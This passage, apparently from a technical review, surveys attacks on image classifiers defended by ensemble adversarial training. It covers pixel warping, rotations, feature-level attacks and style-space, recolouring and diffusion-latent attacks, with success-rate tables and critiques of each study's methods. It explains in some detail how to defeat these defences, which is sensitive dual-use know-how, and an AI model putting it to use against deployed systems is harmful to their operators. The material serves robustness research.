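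Here (u, v) is the point where the pixel's new value is sampled, N(u, v) is the set of its four neighbours, and x_q is the value of the neighbour at (u_q, v_q). Suppose a black pixel has a white pixel on its right and is displaced 0.3 pixels in that direction. Its new value is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 255, or about 77, which is more than nine times a budget of 8 levels. The same displacement changes nothing in an area of uniform colour, so warping mainly changes pixels at edges. Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements there.

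Because the interpolation is differentiable, the attacker can use gradients to adjust all the displacements at once. The attack looks for the displacement field f that minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(x, f) + \tau L_{\mathrm{flow}}(f)$$

The first term measures how far the network is from giving a wrong label t that the attacker has chosen:

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \max\left(\max_{k \ne t} g(x')_k - g(x')_t,\; \kappa\right)$$

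where g(x')_k is the network's score for class k. If the target label scores 3 and the best other label scores 5, the term is 2. Xiao and colleagues set κ to 0, so the term stops falling as soon as the target label draws level.

The second term is a smoothness penalty. It adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels p and q:

$$L_{\mathrm{flow}} = \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{\left(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q\right)^2 + \left(\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q\right)^2}$$

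The weight τ was 0.05. The penalty keeps the warp smooth but doesn't limit how far pixels move. Sliding the whole picture sideways, as in the one-pixel shift, adds nothing to the penalty because every pixel moves by the same amount.

### Success rates on ensemble-trained networks

The attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on five undefended networks, three for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues then trained the same architectures with FGSM adversarial training, ensemble adversarial training and PGD adversarial training. The pixel budget in training was 0.3 on MNIST and 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. They changed some layers in the MNIST architectures they took from Tramèr and colleagues, so networks A to C differ slightly from those given the same letters earlier.

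The table gives success rates in percent. The first three columns of figures are for the ensemble-trained networks, and the last two are for warping against the other defences.

| Network | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | Warping | Warping, FGSM-trained | Warping, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 1.6 | 4.2 | 48.1 | 32.6 | 48.4 |
| MNIST, B | 2.7 | 3.2 | 46.1 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| MNIST, C | 1.5 | 1.0 | 28.8 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
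| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 36.9 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 31.6 |

Warping fooled the ensemble-trained networks 17 to 30 times as often as FGSM did on MNIST, and about four to six times as often on CIFAR-10. The other defences did no better. Averaged over the five networks, warping succeeded 37.7% of the time after FGSM training, 37.9% after ensemble training and 41.4% after PGD training. Apart from network A, the architecture affected warping's success rate more than the defence did. The weakness therefore seems to come from training on small pixel changes in general, and using fixed source networks neither causes nor fixes it.

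Xiao and colleagues write that warping succeeds more than 30% of the time against all the defences, but three entries in their table are slightly lower, at 28.1%, 28.8% and 29.6%, and two of these are for ensemble-trained networks. They also write that the pixel attacks succeed less than 10% of the time, which holds on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where FGSM succeeded 22.8% of the time against the PGD-trained ResNet-32. Some of these successes may be ordinary errors, since PGD training often lowers accuracy on clean images, but they do not report the defended networks' clean accuracy.

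The FGSM column gives a rough upper limit on how many clean images the ensemble-trained networks misclassified. If the success rates count every misclassified image, the ResNet-32 probably got no more than about 10% of the clean images wrong. Warping would then have added at least 27 percentage points to its error rate, and at least 25 to the wide ResNet's.

### Evidence that the warps were transferred

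It matters a great deal whether the attacker computed these warps on the defended networks or on undefended ones. Xiao and colleagues say they generated the images in the white-box setting and then tested the defences against them. This suggests that they attacked the undefended networks and gave the resulting images to the defended ones, but they don't say so explicitly.

The Carlini-Wagner results support this reading. The attack fooled the PGD-trained ResNet-32 on 21.4% of images and the PGD-trained wide ResNet on 13.9%. Both rates are far below the 54% error rate of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network under white-box attacks at the same budget. A white-box version should also have fooled the ensemble-trained networks on much more than 1% to 10% of images, because Tramèr and colleagues found their own networks vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks.

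In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues blurred the warped images by averaging each 3-by-3 block of pixels before an undefended network classified them. This restored accuracy to 59–80% on MNIST and 45–50% on CIFAR-10. They then computed new warps against the network with the filter built in, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. They call this an adaptive attack and describe no such attack on the adversarially trained networks.

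If the warps were transferred, the success rates in the table are lower bounds on what a white-box attacker could achieve, since that attacker could at least reuse the same images. Setting κ to 0 probably also lowered the rates, because continuing the search does little to improve its objective once the source network scores the wrong label slightly above the others. The rates may be lower still if success required the defended network to give the particular label the attack targeted. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether it did or whether any wrong label counted.

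However, the experiment doesn't test the transferred warps on a second undefended network with the same architecture, which would be the right baseline. The success rates near 100% on undefended networks can't serve as that baseline because they come from white-box attacks. If transferred warps fooled the second network 80% of the time, ensemble training would have roughly halved their success, but a rate of 40% would mean the training made little difference. The results show that the protection against pixel changes does not fully carry over to warps, but not whether some of it does.

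### How natural the warped images look

To find out whether people notice the warping, Xiao and colleagues made 600 images from an ImageNet-compatible set and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each trial showed an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds. The participant then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. In total, 93 people made 2,740 judgements, with a limit of 50 trials per person.

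Participants chose the warped image in 47.01% of trials, with a margin of 1.96 points. If nobody could tell the images apart, the figure would be about 50%. For 2,740 independent judgements, a 95% margin would be about 1.9 points, so the three-point difference is probably real, though it means people could only barely tell the images apart.

The study provides less evidence about the networks in the table because its images were ImageNet photographs. The tests of the defences used MNIST digits and small CIFAR-10 pictures, which have far fewer pixels, so a warp is harder to hide. In an appendix on these ImageNet-compatible images, Xiao and colleagues also describe tuning τ to get the smallest deformation that still fooled the network, and the study may have used images made this way. Participants judged realism and did not name the object. A warped 4 can look like natural handwriting and still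 read as a 9, so to test whether warping preserves the label, researchers would have to ask people what digit they see. Xiao and colleagues show examples in which the original digit is still recognizable, but they report no such test.

### Turned pictures and the released models

Wan, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose*, tested the three released ensemble-trained models on 1,000 images from the 2017 competition. In their simplest experiment, they only swapped the rows and columns of each image, which is a quarter turn combined with a mirror flip, and gave the result to seven networks. The table shows error rates in percent.

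| Network | Original images | Transposed images | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.6 | 50.4 | 46.8 |
| ens3 | 6.1 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| ens4 | 8.2 | 54.6 | 46.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| IncRes-v2-ens | 2.2 | 46.2 | 44.0 |
| Inception v4 | 2.4 | 45.0 | 42.6 |
| ResNet v2, 101 layers | 3.5 | 50.8 | 47.3 |

The transposition experiment includes an undefended baseline, which the warping study lacks. Transposing the images added 46.8 points of error to the undefended Inception v3 and about the same to ens3 and ens4, which share its architecture. The result for Inception ResNet v2 is similar, so ensemble training gave no visible protection. Transposed images are unusual inputs, and these networks probably saw few or none in training. The experiment shows no general gain in tolerance for moved pixels, but it does not test small changes that people would overlook.

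The second experiment uses much smaller rotations. Wan and colleagues computed norm-bounded transfer attacks at a budget of 16 levels, then rotated the attacked images by one degree. On an image 299 pixels square, this moves the corners by about 3.7 pixels, enough to take most images outside the norm ball. The next table shows the success rates, in percent, of four attacks computed on Inception v3, before and after a rotation to the left.

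| Attack | Inception v4 | ens3 | ens4 | IncRes-v2-ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input diversity | 65.4 → 69.8 | 27.1 → 37.9 | 27.4 → 38.1 | 13.7 → 23.8 |
| Blurred gradients | 38.2 → 41.9 | 29.9 → 33.8 | 30.9 → 33.4 | 22.5 → 25.0 |
| Momentum with a preliminary search | 52.6 → 53.3 | 15.5 → 23.8 | 14.9 → 23.6 | 6.2 → 13.0 |
| Shuffled and rotated blocks | 94.2 → 95.5 | 48.4 → 72.5 | 49.4 → 68.5 | 27.4 → 51.8 |

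Rotating the images barely helped attacks on the undefended Inception v4, but it raised success rates against the ensemble-trained models by as much as 24 percentage points. The momentum attack gained less than a point on Inception v4 even though its success rate there had plenty of room to rise, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the difference. When the attacker used four source networks at once, a one-degree rotation raised the best success rate on IncRes-v2-ens from 83.4% to 93.8%.

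Wan and colleagues trace the effect to visible changes in the first convolutional layer of ens3, which they illustrate with a single image. More specifically, the pattern across attacks suggests that the ensemble-trained models may have learned to resist the fine detail of pixel perturbations, and that a slight rotation disturbs this detail. Rotation helped perturbations from blurred gradients the least, and these have little fine detail to disturb. However, Wan and colleagues do not report how often a one-degree rotation fools the networks without an attack, so some of the added errors may come from the rotation alone.

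Their headline result is that transposing attacked images raises success rates by up to 803%. This figure comes from the momentum attack on IncRes-v2-ens, where the success rate rose from 6.2% to 56.0%. But transposing clean images already produces a 46.2% error rate on that network, so the attack itself contributed only about ten percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, the one-degree rotation brought no improvement. Wan and colleagues suggest that the best angle may depend on the dataset. A simpler explanation is that one degree moves the corner of a 32-pixel image by only about 0.4 pixels, so the picture does not change if the software rounds positions to the nearest pixel.

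### Searching for the worst rotation

Engstrom and colleagues searched for the rotations and shifts that did the most damage to undefended and PGD-trained networks, whereas all the tests described so far applied a change without such a search. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their grid search tries 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, or 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of each image, and counts an error if the network misclassifies any of them.

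In *Toward Adversarial Robustness via Semi-supervised Robust Training*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran the same kind of search on their own networks, which they trained with only 10,000 labelled images. The table gives accuracy in percent against the worst shift, the worst rotation and the worst combination.

| Study | Data | Training | Clean | Shifts | Rotations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
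| Engstrom and colleagues | MNIST | Standard | 99.3 | 89.8 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| | | PGD | 98.7 | 34.1 | 72.0 | 1.2 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| | | PGD | 80.2 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 |
| Li and colleagues | MNIST | Standard | 97.2 | 5.1 | 51.3 | 0.0 |
| | | PGD | 98.0 | 10.7 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Standard | 80.6 | 19.7 | 10.7 | 0.1 |
| | | PGD | 65.6 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 0.2 |

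Networks trained with PGD had at most 6% accuracy against the worst combination. Li and colleagues conclude that pixel-based training has almost no benefit for spatial robustness. In one case, it lowered accuracy against shifts on MNIST from 89.8% to 34.1%. The second study found a small gain there instead, so the drop may be specific to one network.

Rotating or shifting an image also cuts off its edges, which might remove part of the object. To test whether this explained the errors, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested standard networks on images with a wide black border, so that nothing was cut off. Accuracy against the grid search was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

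Engstrom and colleagues found that the effects of rotations and pixel perturbations on accuracy roughly add up. In the MNIST rotation test of Tramèr and colleagues, the combined effect was larger. The network that rounds its inputs, which had no adversarial training, misclassified 35% of the digits under both, more than twice the sum of the errors that the rotation and the pixel attack caused separately. The test used one fixed angle, so searching over angles could have raised the error rate further.

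### Gradients and grid searches

Gradient attacks that rotate and shift images lower accuracy much less than a grid search does. Engstrom and colleagues reduced the accuracy of their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network to 33.2% with 200 gradient steps, to 19.4% by choosing the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, and to 6.0% with a grid search. They plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many small peaks, where a gradient attack gets stuck.

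Zhang and Wang (2019) found in *Joint Adversarial Training* that gradients are effective for finding adversarial warps. Their attack resembles PGD, but it limits how far each pixel moves instead of how much its value changes. At each step, it scales the gradient for each pixel's displacement to length 1, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and changes the displacement by a fixed amount in that direction. It then shortens any displacement that exceeds the limit. This explicit limit, which stAdv lacks, makes it easier to compare networks.

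They considered a budget of about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10, or 1% of the image width, a reasonable balance between image quality and damage. They report that budgets of up to half a pixel significantly reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. A single step did considerable damage, and more steps did more. Gradients may have worked here because of the number of parameters. A rotation with a shift has three, whereas a warp of a 32-by-32-pixel image has 2,048, which gives the attack many more ways to raise the loss from any starting point.

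Any gradient masking that remains in an ensemble-trained network would weaken a white-box warping attack, as it weakens FGSM, because the gradient for a displacement depends on the gradients for the pixel values. A grid search over rotations avoids this problem because it needs only the labels the network returns.

No one seems to have published either test for an ensemble-trained network. Later warping attacks have targeted other networks, such as the five standard pre-trained networks in *SSTA* (2023). A grid search on the released models would take little compute, since 775 queries per image is less than a tenth of the 10,000 that Li and Chen allowed in their attack on ens4. The undefended ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues provides a rough baseline. Its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 47.8% against the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, and to 31.4% against the full grid.

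## Tests with attacks on a network's internal features

The two kinds of "feature-level" attack work on the activations in a network's middle layers, whereas warps and rotations move pixels. Feature-objective attacks stay within epsilon, and several groups have run them on the released ensemble-trained models. Style-space attacks have no pixel budget, and the evidence on them comes mostly from other defences.

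### Suppressing the features that networks share

Ordinary transfer attacks raise the loss at the source network's output. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this makes the perturbation too specific to that network. A classifier relies both on features of the object and on incidental patterns that happen to help that one network. Networks trained for the same task should share the object features but not the incidental patterns, so a perturbation that suppresses the shared object features should also fool a network that the attacker has never seen.

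Their attack, FIA, works as follows:

1. The attacker picks a middle layer of the source network and makes 30 copies of the image, each with random pixels set to zero.
2. For each copy, the attacker computes how strongly the correct class's score depends on each activation in that layer. Averaging over the copies gives every activation a weight. The incidental patterns vary from copy to copy and tend to cancel out.
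3. The attacker changes the pixels in ten momentum steps to lower the weighted sum of the activations, and clips the result to epsilon.

If F(x) stands for the layer's activations, s_y for the score of the correct class and M_n for a random mask, the weights and the objective are

$$w = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{30} \frac{\partial s_y(x \odot M_n)}{\partial F(x \odot M_n)}, \qquad \min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_j w_j F_j(x')$$

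where C scales the weights to a total length of 1. Suppose a layer has three activations of 4, 2 and 5, with weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0 (before scaling). The weighted sum is 1.4. If the attack changes the activations to 1, 4 and 5, the sum falls to −0.7, because the feature that supported the correct label is weaker and the one that opposed it is stronger. The third activation has no weight, so the attack gains nothing by changing it.

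Wang and colleagues attack middle layers because early layers hold only basic patterns and late layers are specific to one network. In their experiments, attacks on middle layers had the highest transfer rates.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a gradient can understate a feature's importance. Suppose a feature raises the class score by 10 points as its activation grows from 0 to 2, but has no further effect as the activation grows to its actual value of 5. The gradient at 5 is zero, although the feature contributed all 10 points. The paper's attack, NAA, averages the gradient over a series of images that brighten from black to the original. If the activation grows evenly from 0 to 5 over the series, the average gradient is 2, and multiplying it by the activation of 5 gives the full 10 points.

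They also test the idea that only important features matter. An older attack, NRDM, distorts all the activations of a layer as much as possible without weighting them. With Inception v3 as the source, NRDM fooled an undefended Inception v4 on 61.3% of images, compared with 41.1% for the plain momentum attack. On ens3, NRDM did worse than momentum, at 9.8% compared with 16.0%, while NAA reached 50.5%. Ensemble training seems to have made ens3 less sensitive to general distortion while leaving it dependent on the features that matter most to an undefended network.

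*Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) keeps FIA's objective but changes how the attacker makes the copies. Luo, Ge and colleagues argue that masking pixels mostly disturbs an image's large-scale content, whereas classifiers also depend on fine texture and edges. Their attack, SAFER, replaces some blocks of the image with blocks from another picture, converts the result to its frequency spectrum, and adds a weaker, rotated copy of that spectrum. This disturbs coarse and fine detail together. With Inception v3 as the source, replacing blocks alone fooled ens3 on 32.6% of images, mixing frequencies alone on 47.9%, and both together on 52.5%.

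### Success rates on the released models

The table gives success rates in percent from experiments by Luo and colleagues, who used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images and limited the change to each pixel value to 16 levels out of 255. Each cell lists the rates against ens3, ens4 and IncRes-v2-ens, in that order. RPA is a variant of FIA that masks patches of different sizes. The last column combines Inception v3, Inception v4 and the ResNet.

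| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | ResNet v2, 152 layers | VGG-16 | Three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 15.4 / 15.9 / 7.7 | 18.5 / 18.3 / 9.2 | 24.5 / 24.3 / 12.0 | 76.6 / 73.2 / 62.2 | 32.0 / 31.8 / 18.6 |
| FIA | 43.3 / 43.6 / 23.5 | 39.4 / 39.2 / 23.8 | 52.9 / 48.6 / 34.0 | 91.8 / 92.3 / 86.6 | 60.9 / 57.5 / 42.1 |
| RPA | 44.8 / 45.0 / 25.7 | 44.2 / 43.5 / 25.7 | 56.4 / 50.8 / 37.6 | 92.5 / 93.2 / 88.3 | 60.6 / 57.9 / 45.4 |
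| NAA | 49.9 / 50.2 / 30.2 | 47.2 / 45.7 / 31.2 | 59.5 / 56.3 / 43.5 | 91.1 / 90.3 / 82.6 | 66.0 / 65.2 / 51.2 |
| SAFER | 50.5 / 51.2 / 31.5 | 51.3 / 49.0 / 31.4 | 61.5 / 58.6 / 44.9 | 93.5 / 93.4 / 90.0 | 71.8 / 69.7 / 53.8 |

All of these perturbations stay inside the norm ball, and the attacker computed them on other networks. Tramèr and colleagues designed their method to resist this kind of attack, so the success rates show that it fails at its intended task.

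Switching from the momentum attack to a feature objective roughly tripled the success rate on ens3 with Inception v3 as the source. The differences among the feature-objective attacks are smaller and partly noise. SAFER with Inception v3 fooled ens3 on 50.5% of images in the main comparison and 52.5% in the ablation, so its 0.6-point lead over NAA means little.

The source network mattered even more than the objective. With VGG-16, an older and simpler design, the momentum attack alone fooled ens3 more often than SAFER did with three newer networks combined. Wang and colleagues, who also got their best results from VGG-16, suggest that larger networks have more poor local optima where the search can get stuck. But this doesn't easily explain why VGG-16 did especially well against defended networks. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the momentum attack from VGG-16 fooled the undefended Inception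 ResNet v2 on 76.4% of images and the defended IncRes-v2-ens on 62.2%. SAFER from the ResNet fooled the undefended network more often (84.5%) and the defended one less often (44.9%).

The fixed source networks used to train the released models did not include a VGG network, and neither did the original holdouts. The protection may therefore be partly specific to the families of networks used in training. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues' results for the same comparison, with FIA instead of SAFER, show a much smaller contrast (74.6% and 45.0% for VGG-16, 77.8% and 41.7% for the ResNet).

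Attacks without a feature objective can reach similar rates. In the same study, FIA from Inception v3 fooled ens3, ens4 and IncRes-v2-ens on 43.9%, 42.0% and 23.5% of images, while a pixel-based attack that combined patch-wise noise, blurred gradients and input diversity reached 43.1%, 47.3% and 31.4%. Combining the two attacks raised the rates to 62.5%, 63.2% and 50.9%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025), which also uses no feature objective, reports 42.3% on ens3 and 44.3% on ens4 from the same source model.

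Wang and colleagues also tuned their attack for defended targets, masking 10% of the pixels instead of 30% after comparing success rates on ens4 and another adversarially trained network. An attacker who cannot query the target could not do this, but could tune on a public defended model and hope the setting carries over.

### A source network trained without labels

If networks share features because they all need them to recognize objects, the source network doesn't have to be a classifier. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, used two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Both had learned from images without labels, DINO by comparing different views of an image and MAE by filling in hidden patches. The researchers trained a generator to produce perturbations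 that make both transformers' activations as different as possible from those on the clean image.

The perturbed images fooled ens3 68.2% of the time, ens4 62.7% and IncRes-v2-ens 52.5%, apparently with a budget of only 10 levels. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network's features more resilient, but that the network must still use the same essential features to classify.

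Wu and colleagues also tested each transformer alone. Perturbations from DINO and MAE succeeded about equally often on an undefended Inception v3 (78.5% and 77.8%), but on ens3 DINO's reached 54.1% and MAE's 32.4%. According to Wu and colleagues, DINO mainly captures overall shape and MAE local texture. If that explains the gap, ensemble training protects better against disturbed texture than against disturbed shape. This would fit Wan and colleagues' results with one-degree rotations, which also suggested that the released models resist the fine detail of a perturbation. But the two transformers differ in other ways, including which internal quantities the attack used.

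### How the style-space attack works

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, change a network's activations directly and then turn them back into an image. They borrow from style transfer, the technique that makes a photograph look like a painting. The first layers of a network turn an image into a set of channels, each a grid of activations. In style transfer, the pattern within a channel represents the image's content, while the channel's mean and spread represent its style, such as vivid colours or sharp outlines.

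The attack has four parts:

1. An encoder, made of the first layers of a VGG-19 network, converts the image into channels.
2. The attacker multiplies each channel's mean by one factor and its spread by another.
3. A decoder converts the altered channels into a picture.
4. The target network classifies the picture. The attacker uses the gradient to adjust the factors and repeats the process from the second step.

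For the activation B_hwc at position (h, w) of channel c, with channel mean μ_c, the change is

$$B'_{hwc} = e^{\tau^{\sigma}_c}\left(B_{hwc} - \mu_c\right) + e^{\tau^{\mu}_c}\mu_c, \qquad |\tau^{\sigma}_c| \le \ln 1.5, \quad |\tau^{\mu}_c| \le \ln 1.5$$

Each factor therefore lies between 1/1.5 (about 0.67) and 1.5, or between 0.5 and 2 in targeted attacks. Suppose a channel has activations of 3, 6 and 9. If the attacker lowers the mean from 6 to 4 and multiplies the spread by 1.5, the activations become −0.5, 4 and 8.5. Their order and relative gaps stay the same, which is meant to preserve content.

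The decoder has to turn unfamiliar combinations of means and spreads into natural images. Xu and colleagues trained it on pairs of images from the same class, assuming that such images share content and differ mainly in style. For each pair, the decoder had to generate an image from the channel patterns of one image and the means and spreads of the other.

Even a trained decoder can distort the content, so the attack minimizes the sum of two losses. The adversarial loss falls as the target network moves towards a wrong label. The content loss compares the altered channels B′ with the channels that the encoder E computes from the finished picture x′:

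$$L_{\mathrm{content}} = \left\| E(x') - B' \right\|_2$$

A high content loss means that the picture no longer contains what the attacker tried to put in it.

The finished images lie far outside the norm ball. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the largest pixel change was 0.27 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 69 of 255 levels, compared with 8 for PGD. Most of this comes from imperfect reconstruction, since an image that passes through the encoder and decoder with no change of style already differs by 0.19, or about 48 levels. The change of style matters more in the L2 norm, where it raises the distance from 1.85 to 4.08.

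### Results against other defences

Xu and colleagues attacked several defended networks with full access. The table gives accuracy in percent. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness, and PixelDP certifies that small pixel changes cannot alter a prediction. The feature-denoising network filters its activations. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

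| Data | Defence | No attack | Decoder only | PGD | Style-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Adversarial training with domain adaptation | 84.84 | 84.81 | 52.84 | 2.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD adversarial training | 77.84 | 77.35 | 41.43 | 7.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.97 | 84.01 | 54.02 | 8.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | PixelDP | 44.3 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Feature denoising (untargeted, top-1) | 51.25 | 54.00 | 12.50 | 1.25 |

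The "decoder only" column is a control. Reconstruction alone moves images far outside the ball but barely affects accuracy, so the errors come from the search for a damaging style.

Assuming that images misclassified before an attack stayed misclassified under it, PGD succeeded on about 47% of the images that the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had classified correctly, and the style-space attack succeeded on about 91%. For the feature-denoising network on ImageNet, the rates were about 76% and 98%. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence of the limits of norm-bounded training, because that network already failed on most images under attacks inside the norm ball.

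A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 includes the undefended baseline. PGD adversarial training reduced PGD's success rate from 99.6% to 44.2%, but reduced the style-space attack's success rate only from 100% to 94.0%. A detector built for pixel attacks flagged 99.61% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 but only 0.04% of style-space images, which is less than the 0.95% of clean images it flagged by mistake.

Xu and colleagues also report that the attack changes activations about as much as PGD does, with L2 distances of 43.4 and 41.7 on the PGD-trained network. But before measuring, they subtract each channel's mean and divide by its spread, which removes the change that the attack makes. The similar distances suggest that the attack disturbs content about as much as PGD does, but they don't show that it changes style only slightly.

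110 people saw pairs of original and altered images for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered image 41.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack is therefore more noticeable than its authors imply by calling it "largely imperceptible", though many altered images passed as real.

The images in this test came from attacks on an undefended ResNet-50. Fooling a defended network may take a more visible change. When people compared style-space and PGD images made to fool the feature-denoising network, they preferred the PGD image 60% of the time, but the style-space attack had a success rate of 88%, compared with 58% for PGD. As in the study of warped images, participants judged realism and did not name the object, so neither comparison confirms that the original label still applied.

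### From other defences to ensemble adversarial training

Xu and colleagues did not test ensemble adversarial training. Their results bear on it only through an argument from similar defences.

PGD adversarial training and ensemble adversarial training both teach a network to classify images with small pixel changes, and neither includes images with altered styles. PGD training is the more thorough of the two inside the norm ball, so if a PGD-trained network loses most of its accuracy when styles change, a network trained on weaker perturbations of the same kind should too. The warping study of Xiao and colleagues gives some support for this inference, since its attack succeeded about equally often after both kinds of training.

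This reasoning assumes that more robustness inside the ball never comes with less robustness outside it, which is not always true. In the MNIST experiment of Engstrom and colleagues, PGD training sharply lowered accuracy against shifts. A network with weaker protection against pixel changes could therefore do better against some other change. PGD training doesn't affect all changes outside the ball equally either. Xu and colleagues found that it reduced the success of an attack on texture from 100% to 78.8%, a much larger effect than on their own attack. (Their appendix describes this training as ineffective against the texture attack, but the figures support the main text.)

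PGD-trained and ensemble-trained networks also respond differently to attacks on shared features. Zhang and colleagues combined several attacks with input transformations and computed them on Inception v3. Replacing the momentum attack with NAA raised the success rate on ens3 from 21.3% to 55.4%, but on a PGD-trained ImageNet network only from 42.6% to 46.8%. Much of the PGD-trained network's error probably existed without any attack, since even the weakest attack succeeded 41.5% of the time. So PGD training seems to have changed which features the network relies on, in a way that ensemble training did not.

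In this case, though, the difference makes it more likely that the released models are vulnerable. They depend heavily on the same features as undefended networks, and the style-space attack succeeded on every image against an undefended network. Ensemble training would have to protect against changes of style while leaving most of that dependence in place. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the released models are vulnerable to a white-box style-space attack, but the success rate is unknown.

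As with warps, gradient masking could make the measured success rate misleadingly low. This is probably a minor concern for the released models, because iterative white-box attacks that change pixels fool them on nearly every image.

A more serious limit on the argument is that the style-space results come from white-box attacks, whereas Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness to transfer attacks. To test whether that robustness extends to style, an experimenter would have to compute altered images on an undefended network and give them to both ens3 and a second undefended network. Images that had only passed through the decoder would serve as a control.

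*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) reports the closest experiment. It turns the style-space attack into a transfer attack by adding momentum and input diversity. The attacker computes the style change on one group of networks and gradually raises the limit on the factors. The search stops when a separate validation network gives the correct label a low enough probability, so images that are easy to attack need only a slight change.

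Liu and colleagues report that the resulting images transfer well to adversarially robust models. However, they list ens3 and IncRes-v2-ens among the ten networks used to generate the images. The attacker uses these ensemble-trained models to find the altered style or decide when to stop, so their errors cannot measure resistance to a transferred change of style.

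## Tests with recoloured and generated images, and how people judge them

Attacks that recolour a picture, or have a diffusion model redraw it, have been tested more fairly than the transferred style-space attack of Liu and colleagues. Three groups used a single undefended network to make such images, then tested them on ensemble-trained models. All three were proposing new attacks and used the released models as a standard target, so readers have to work out the effect of ensemble training from their tables.

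### Two ways to recolour a picture

A colour has a hue (its position on a colour wheel), a saturation (how vivid it is) and a value (the largest of its red, green and blue amounts). A pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 100 is a dull red. Turning its hue by a third of the wheel gives red 100, green 200 and blue 100, a dull green with the same saturation and value. The red and green amounts have each changed by 100 levels, more than six times a budget of 16.

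Hosseini and Poovendran proposed an attack in 2018 that shifts the hue and saturation of every pixel by the same amounts and leaves the value alone:

$$H' = (H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad S' = \min(\max(S + \delta_S, 0), 1), \qquad V' = V$$

The attacker chooses only two numbers, the hue shift δ_H and the saturation shift δ_S, and tries up to 1,000 combinations, stopping if one fools the network. Objects keep their outlines, but because the same shifts apply to the whole picture, they can easily turn a face green.

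Natural Color Fool (NCF), published in 2022, avoids this by recolouring each region separately. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a study of how visible such attacks are, describes the method and its settings. A segmentation network divides the picture into regions, and the attack gives each one colours from a library of realistic colour distributions built from labelled scenes. It makes 50 random searches for a damaging choice of colours and refines the colour mapping in 15 steps of 0.013, limiting the total change to 0.2.

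Two older attacks also work by region. ColorFool freely recolours areas that look natural in many colours, such as a wall, but restricts how it recolours people and skies. cAdv takes a network that colours grey pictures and gives it misleading colour hints for some regions.

### Editing the latent of a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy picture. It generates a new picture by starting from noise and removing a little at each step. Most of these attacks use Stable Diffusion, which works on a latent, a smaller grid of numbers that an encoder computes from the picture. A decoder then turns the latent back into a picture. Changing the latent can alter a shape or texture across many pixels.

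Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, present an attack of this kind called DiffAttack. It works as follows:

1. The attacker encodes the picture and runs the denoising process backwards for 5 of its 20 steps. This gives a slightly noisy latent from which the model can reconstruct the picture closely.
2. The attacker changes the latent, lets the model remove the noise and decodes the result.
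3. A substitute network classifies the decoded picture. The attacker uses the gradient to adjust the latent and returns to step 2, for 30 rounds in total.

If z is the latent, x′(z) the decoded picture and L the substitute's loss, the attacker minimizes

$$-\alpha\, L(\theta, x'(z), y) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(A(z)) + \gamma \left\| S(z) - S(z_0) \right\|_2^2$$

The first term rewards fooling the substitute. In the second, A is an attention map that shows how strongly the diffusion model connects each part of the picture with the name of the correct class. Suppose four parts of a picture have attention of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The variance is about 0.07. It would be zero if all four had 0.25, so minimizing the variance spreads the model's attention away from the object. Chen and colleagues expect images that confuse the diffusion model in this way to fool unfamiliar classifiers too. In their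 ablation, adding this term lowered the average accuracy of other networks only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.4%.

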